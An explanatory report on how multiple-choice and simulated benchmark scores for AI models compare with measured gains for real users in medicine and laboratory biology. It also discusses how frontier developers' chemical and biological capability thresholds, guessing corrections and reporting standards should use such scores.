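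Each case comes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system can then ask questions and order tests, and gets one attempt at a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as a gatekeeper and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If the original doctors never ordered a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

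There are no options to choose from. A second language model compares each diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if both would lead to largely the same treatment. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, their grades differed from the model's on five, and in four of those the model had rejected a diagnosis that the physicians accepted.

Nori and colleagues argue that multiple-choice medical tests can overstate a model's competence, because they supply all the findings at once along with a list of possible diagnoses. GPT-4o scored 85% on the five-option MedQA questions that Cavalin and colleagues used, or 81% after correcting for guessing, but 49.3% on the step-by-step journal cases. Those cases are also much harder, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the format.

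For the final study, Park Jeong-min (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, gives these figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and web search, 22% without |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Reference materials raised the physicians' score on the journal cases by 14 points. Without them, MAI-DxO would have looked nearly four times as accurate as the physicians instead of a little over twice.

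The choice of physicians probably matters at least as much. They were internists and generalists, and Park cites a criticism from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams would handle such cases in a real hospital. Each journal case has a published diagnosis, so someone eventually reached it. The physicians' 36% is a baseline for generalists working alone, and a team of specialists might do far better.

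The emergency cases are closer to a generalist's ordinary work, and MAI-DxO's lead on them is smaller, at 33 points instead of 47. Memorisation is also less likely to explain the lead on these cases. The journal cases go back to 2017, so a model's training data may include some of the published articles, but it is less likely to include ordinary hospital records.

A separate study of emergency patients found a much narrower lead. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the model worked from text alone. A doctor treating a patient also has to interpret images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

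EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that MAI-DxO's results come from a simulation, which did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) raises the same concern about most comparisons between AI and physicians, because they use simulated patients and tidy case histories.

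### Novices in a laboratory

In all these comparisons, the model or system gives the final answer itself. Trials of what people achieve with a model's help have had less impressive results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of biology laboratory tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks, ran without the usual safety classifiers.

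The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, this is weak evidence that the models didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

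Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. On the core task with the most successes, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

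The participants' chat logs and surveys help explain why models with high benchmark scores weren't more useful. On one of the more technical tasks, the models often gave wrong details, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. On the core task with the most successes, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less. During the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

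The trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. These models are far behind GPT-6 Astra, so the trial can't show how much a novice would gain from today's best models.

### Medical decisions with a chatbot

An Oxford-led trial gives a better idea of where the benefit is lost, because it tested the same models with and without users. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants listed the conditions they thought might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a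 control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more often than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

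The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If a third of the model users named one, nearly half of the control group did.

Only the question about the course of action was multiple-choice, with a chance baseline of 20%. People across all four groups chose correctly 43.0% of the time, or 28.8% after correcting for guessing. The models were correct 56.3% of the time, or 45.4% after correction. The correction widens the gap from 13 to 17 percentage points, so guessing can't explain the gap.

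Information got lost in both directions between users and models. When the models had the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, but in conversations with users they did so only 66% to 73% of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

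Users then had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were right, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether multiple-choice scores predicted these results. They scored each model on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared its score for each scenario with the scores of people using that model. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. The lack of correlation is less striking than those examples because each scenario had only about 24 questions on average. With that few questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about eight points,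 enough to hide a moderate relationship. Simulated participants, played by a language model, scored higher than the human participants, and their scores did not predict the human results well either.

Participants earned £2.25 each and were only imagining they were ill, so they may have tried less hard than real patients would. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will do better.

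### A model's score and a user's gain

The high scores of models working alone don't conflict with the disappointing trials, because the two kinds of study measure different quantities. A model's score is the share of problems it solves when someone has already stated each problem in full or, as with MAI-DxO, when it can ask for whatever it needs. A user's gain is a difference:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it}).$$

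The first term depends on what the user tells the model and whether they can recognise a good answer and act on it. The second depends on what other resources are available. In both trials, the comparison group could search the internet.

In the Oxford trial, at most 34.5% of users named a relevant condition, although the models on their own could do so 94.9% of the time. If the models had been perfect and the same proportion of their correct answers had been lost in use, the users' rate would have risen only to about 36%. A model with a higher benchmark score could have helped these users very little unless it also got more information out of them or made its best suggestion easier to recognise.

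Professionals can also have difficulty benefiting from AI help. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and the AI alone did better than either. In another study, physicians with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and the model alone did better than both groups.

A high score is a better guide to how much a model helps a user when the user can hand over the whole problem and use the answer as it is, as with many of the physics calculations. A physicist from a neighbouring field, who would need much longer than a specialist to do the calculation, could paste in the question and get a number for a few dollars, though checking it might still take a specialist. The score is a weaker guide for a novice in a laboratory, who has to carry out the model's instructions by hand and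 notice when something has gone wrong.

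## Multiple-choice scores in capability thresholds

Trials with real users take months, and a developer often has to decide sooner whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. The decision usually depends on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or reconsider the release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with policies that use such thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

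### Thresholds in words, scores as evidence

Developers mostly define their thresholds by what somebody could do with the model. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns weapons that already exist. According to McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic both treat helping a malicious novice develop such weapons as a sign of high risk. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

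California's law on frontier AI, as quoted in a version of xAI's safety framework (xAI, 2025), covers catastrophic risks that include a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Here "expert-level" describes the help a person receives, not the model's own score on a test.

None of these definitions contains a score, so each developer has to decide which results would show that a model has reached the threshold. Multiple-choice tests are a large part of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted the biological evaluations in developers' model cards, the documents that report a model's test results. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages don't measure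 how much the question sets influenced the decision. Epoch AI also points out that outsiders can compare scores on such tests across companies and over time, which is an advantage.

Anthropic combines multiple-choice scores with other methods. For Claude Mythos Preview, it reported expert red teaming (specialists probing the model for dangerous help), two trials of whether the model improved people's work, and automated tests for both thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory problems with viruses, among the evidence on CB-1.

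### xAI's tests and cut-offs

xAI once came close to tying a threshold to a multiple-choice score. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) gave 15% on VCT and 65% on WMDP-Bio as examples of possible cut-offs. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The draft put the average score of expert virologists on VCT at 22.1% and that of the best language models at 35.4%, so the leading models were already at more than twice the example cut-off.

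In December 2025, the framework still named both tests, but xAI set its numerical limits on the model's behaviour. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries and lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) names no test and gives no numerical cut-off.

The table lists the multiple-choice results from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) and from the biological and chemical section of its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026). The human scores come from the April card, and the example cut-offs come from the 2025 draft.

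| Test | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.6 | Human score | Example cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 54% | 67.4% | 22% | 15% |
| WMDP-Bio | 91% | 90.0% | 61% | 65% |
| WMDP-Chem | 90% | 85.3% | 43% | – |
| WMDP-Cyber | 91% | 90.1% | – | – |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 79% | – | 79% | – |
| FigQA (figures in biology papers) | 66% | – | 77% | – |
| CloningScenarios (genetic cloning) | 67% | – | 60% | – |
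| LAB-Bench practical questions | – | 80.7% | – | – |
| BixBench (computational biology) | – | 93.8% | – | – |

Neither card gives a chance baseline for any of these tests, and the VCT row shows why one would help. The April card describes VCT only as multiple choice, so a reader who assumed four options would conclude that expert virologists, at 22.1%, did worse than blind guessers, at 25%. The 2025 draft explains that the 22.1% comes from a multiple-response version, in which a test-taker has to pick every correct statement. With five statements, the chance baseline would be 1/32, or about 3%, well below the experts' score. The example cut-off of 15% also makes sense only for this version, because almost any blind guesser would exceed it on a four-option test.

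WMDP does have four options. Correcting for guessing lowers the human score in biology from 61% to 48% and Grok 4.20's from 91% to 88%. In chemistry, the human score drops from 43% to 24%, which raises the ratio of the model's score to the human score from 2.1 to 3.6. Both comparisons may overstate the model's advantage, since xAI notes that the human scores probably understate what specialists with experience of a particular kind of question could do. The text of the April card also groups CloningScenarios with the tests on which Grok 4.20 did worse than people, although in the card's own results the model scored seven points higher.

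In the August card, xAI concludes that Grok 4.6 is below its framework's safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The framework has no numerical threshold that a reader could use to check this. Grok 4.6's VCT score is about three times the human score in the April card, and its WMDP-Bio score is 25 points above the old example cut-off. xAI may still be right about the risk, because its framework also allows for other evidence, such as red teaming by human experts, and an overall judgement. But the multiple-choice scores alone don't support the conclusion, and the card doesn't explain what would have exceeded the thresholds.

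### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should run state-of-the-art evaluations of the most serious risks. These evaluations should measure what they are meant to measure, give evidence about the model's behaviour outside the test, and be reproducible.

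The code allows many kinds of evidence. xAI's June 2026 framework, which follows the code's terminology, lists question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, task-based evaluations, red teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must include a safety margin.

A multiple-choice test with a well-checked answer key and enough questions could give reproducible results and measure what it is supposed to measure. It is a much weaker guide to behaviour outside the test, and correcting for guessing improves only the measurement inside the test. Guessing also makes the safety margin important, because luck can push a model's score below a cut-off as well as above it.

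### Ruling a capability out

McCaslin and colleagues distinguish a rule-out threshold, below which a developer can be confident that a model lacks a capability, from a rule-in threshold, above which the developer can be confident that the model has it. A single test may provide only one of these thresholds. In one of their hypothetical examples, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability, but a higher score as only minor evidence that the model has that ability.

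The asymmetry is reasonable because the test is easier than the work. A model that can't recognise the solution to a laboratory problem among several options is unlikely to be much help to someone working in a laboratory. Because the options help the model, they complicate a developer's claim of expert-level ability but make a poor score stronger evidence that the model lacks it.

Guessing also matters most at low scores. Under the know-or-guess model, a score of 30% on a four-option test corresponds to knowing less than 7% of the answers, and a score of 40% to knowing 20%. A raw score that is one-third higher therefore corresponds to three times as much estimated knowledge. Someone who takes 30% to mean that an AI model knows nearly a third of the material will think it is much closer to a concerning level than it is.

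The opposite mistake can happen when a developer reuses a cut-off on a test with more options, which makes the safety rule more lenient because guessing adds less to the score. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest should score 62.5% with four options and 55% with ten. With a cut-off of 60%, the developer would rule out the capability on the ten-option test but not on the four-option one, even though the model knows the same amount.

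Correcting for guessing does not fix a score that is low for reasons other than lack of knowledge. Claude Fable 5 scored 55.56% on GPQA Diamond when Vals AI counted its refusals as failures, which would put it below a 60% threshold. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which safeguards were active during a test and how much refusals affected the result. They also ask how hard the developer tried to get the model's best performance, since poor prompts or a tight limit on response length can also lower a score.

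Rule-out is becoming less useful for leading models because their scores are so high. If a model scores 90% on WMDP and the human comparison score is 61%, a developer cannot use WMDP to rule out hazardous knowledge and needs a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

### Ruling a capability in

Correcting for guessing hardly changes very high scores. It lowers Grok 4.6's score on WMDP-Bio from 90% to 86.7%, which still passes any plausible cut-off near the human score. The model clearly knows, or can at least recognise, a lot of what the test covers. The inference that this knowledge would enable a person to make something dangerous is weaker.

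In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models with high benchmark scores gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. The trial was small and its models are now old, but it is still a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a model gives novices effective help.

In another invented example, McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer could weigh different sources. A study of novices following a protocol is the primary evidence, red teaming is important, and WMDP is only supporting evidence because of its multiple-choice format and academic style. The developer raises the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold:

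- The model scores above the expert mean on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red teamers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- Internal tests find a major increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel considers stronger safeguards necessary.

Under this rule, a high benchmark score could raise the risk level only if two other conditions already held. This seems about right for multiple-choice results, though requiring three conditions is a judgement, and a more cautious developer might require only two.

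A developer may sensibly add safeguards when it can't rule out a capability, even if it hasn't shown that the model has it. In response to Grok 4.20's results, xAI added filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, though it still doubted that the human comparison was a fair measure of specialists. According to the system card *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI treats the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry and applies the corresponding safeguards. Such precautions require less evidence than a claim that the model is dangerous, because an unnecessary filter usually does less harm than the lack of a necessary one.

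Evidence for the most demanding thresholds comes mainly from sources other than multiple-choice tests. MCNAIR describes Anthropic's CB-2 assessment as dependent on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 evaluation it identifies is an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Designing a sequence is at least closer to what the threshold describes than answering multiple-choice questions.

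### A cut-off at the expert mean

Suppose a developer has a test of 100 four-option questions and sets the threshold at 62, the mean score of the 15 experts in McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical panel. Correcting for guessing lowers 62 to 49.3, so the threshold corresponds to knowing about 49 answers.

Now take a model that knows 45 answers and guesses at the other 55. Its expected score is 58.75, which is safely on the lower side, but it will reach 62 if at least 17 of its guesses are right. The probability is

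$$\sum_{j=17}^{55}\binom{55}{j}\left(\tfrac14\right)^{j}\left(\tfrac34\right)^{55-j} = 0.194,$$

so it crosses the line about one time in five. If the rule requires a score above 62, instead of at least 62, the model needs 18 lucky guesses and the probability drops to 12.3%. A framework that leaves the wording vague could therefore change the odds by a third or more.

For safety, missing a model that is beyond the level of concern is worse than a false alarm. A model that can answer 50 questions without guessing is just beyond that level, but it will score below 62 in 38% of single runs. Lowering the line to 58 as a safety margin reduces this to 4.5%. It also causes more false alarms, because the model that can answer 45 questions without guessing would reach the line 64% of the time instead of 19%.

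More options or more runs can reduce the effect of luck without that trade-off. The table shows how often the model that knows 45 answers would reach the line, assuming that it guesses afresh in every run:

| Test and rule | Line | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, one run | 62 | 19.4% |
| Four options, average of five runs | 62 | 1.6% |
| Four options, average of ten runs | 62 | 0.1% |
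| Four options, best of five runs | 62 | 66% |
| Ten options, one run, same raw line | 62 | 0.002% |
| Ten options, one run, line at the same knowledge | 54.4 | 4.4% |

With ten options and the line still at 62, crossing it by luck is almost impossible. But keeping the line at 62 also makes it stricter, because it now corresponds to knowing 57.8 answers instead of 49.3. For a fair comparison, the line should be 54.4, the expected ten-option score of someone who knows 49.3 answers. The chance of crossing then falls from 19.4% to 4.4%, because blind guesses add less variation and the gap between the model's expected score and the line is slightly wider.

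Averaging several runs works only if the model guesses differently each time. If it repeats its guesses, the chance stays at 19.4%. Taking the best of several runs is much worse for this purpose than using a single run. On a multiple-choice test, the maximum partly reflects luck, so a developer should not compare it with an expert mean. McCaslin and colleagues favour reporting the maximum when a model writes open-ended answers, since one dangerous response can matter.

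The calculation also assumes that the model knows exactly 45 of these 100 questions. More realistically, it knows 45% of the questions that the test's writers could have asked, so it might know more than 45 in a particular set of 100. Allowing for this raises the chance of crossing the threshold in a single run from 19% to about 29%. Even an unlimited number of runs would only lower that chance to about 18%, and the developer needs more questions to reduce it further.

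The threshold of 62 may be the least certain part of the comparison. The confidence interval around the panel's mean extends about ten points in each direction, while luck in guessing typically moves the model's score by only about three. A developer who corrects for guessing but treats 62 as exact leaves the larger source of uncertainty unaddressed.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria. Several of them would help readers to judge a cut-off like this one:

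| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the test | Number of questions the model answered | Length of the full test and how the developer chose any subset |
| Format and scoring | Form of the answers, such as multiple choice | Scoring details that could affect the result, and any changes to the test designer's method |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | Number of runs |
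| Rule-in and rule-out | Whether a score could be strong evidence either way | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Falsification | What results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this publicly or with a credible third party |

A report earns no points for a criterion if it omits most of the required information, including the minimum, and half a point if it provides the minimum but omits other important information.

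Setting the ranges beforehand matters because developers who have seen the score can nearly always justify a threshold on whichever side of it suits them. In the worked example, the expert mean is so uncertain that a developer who had seen a score of 63 could defend either "at least 62" or "at least 65".

None of the criteria explicitly requires developers to report a chance baseline. McCaslin and colleagues do want developers to disclose whether a test has one right answer per question or an unspecified number. They also mention that some test designers have found multiple-response questions harder for models than open-ended ones, because a model can make up for limited knowledge on open-ended questions by writing well. Readers can often work out the baseline from the format, but they may not be able to if a test has mixed formats, partial credit or different numbers of options. If the criterion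 on format and scoring also required the baseline, a developer would have to write only one more line.

The two xAI cards do poorly on several of these points. Neither gives confidence intervals, the number of runs or the number of questions per test for its biology and chemistry scores, which makes even a simple comparison hard to interpret. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the score on LAB-Bench's practical multiple-choice questions rose from 71.1% to 80.7%, while the score on an open-ended test of laboratory protocols fell from 87.0% to 79.6%. Grok 4.6 may be better at recognising answers but worse at producing them. However, if the open-ended test has about 100 questions, the fall has a standard error of about five points and could be due to chance.

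### Whether to correct the cut-off

If a cut-off and a score come from the same test under the same rules, and nobody leaves blanks, correcting both for guessing can't change the decision. For example, a score of at least 62 is equivalent to a chance-adjusted score of at least 49.3. The reason to correct is therefore to compare scores between tests.

A cut-off of 60% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers on a two-option test, 46.7% with four options, 50% with five and 55.6% with ten. A framework that applied one raw percentage to all of them would be stricter on some tests than on others for no good reason. A developer could instead set a single cut-off for corrected scores, which would mean roughly the same on each test as far as the know-or-guess model holds, though the tests might still differ in difficulty.

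Correction also matters if a framework sets its threshold at a fraction of the expert mean, such as 80%. In raw scores, that threshold is 80% of 62, or 49.6. In corrected scores, it is 80% of 49.3, or 39.5, which corresponds to a raw score of 54.6. A model with a raw score of 52 would therefore reach the raw threshold but not the corrected one. The corrected threshold better reflects the share of the experts' knowledge that the model has, but the raw threshold triggers safeguards sooner.

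Raw scores are simpler, and the expert norm is usually on that scale already. Correcting for guessing adds a step where a developer can make a mistake, and the natural mistake makes a model look safer. A developer who corrects the model's score but not the expert mean of 62% will not flag the model as expert-level until its raw score reaches 71.5%.

A more substantive reason for caution is that correcting for guessing reduces the credit a model gets for partial knowledge. Yet partial knowledge helps a malicious user if it leaves them two procedures to try instead of four. When the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability, a score that errs on the high side is safer.

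For a threshold on a single test, it is therefore better for the developer to fix a raw cut-off in advance and report the chance baseline and corrected scores alongside it. Corrected scores become necessary when a framework combines several test formats or moves its cut-off to a new test. Neither raw nor corrected scores improve the evidence that a high score predicts harm.

### Perplexity as a limit

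A limit on capability could also use a yardstick that has no answer options at all. One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens, with $p_i$ the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the standard definition is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave each actual token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is calculated from the model's probabilities, so a lucky guess doesn't earn full credit and the score needs no correction for guessing.

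However, a limit on perplexity could miss much of a model's capability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, can make it much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Perplexity avoids the problem of guessing, but it is an even less direct measure of what people could do with a model than a virology test is.
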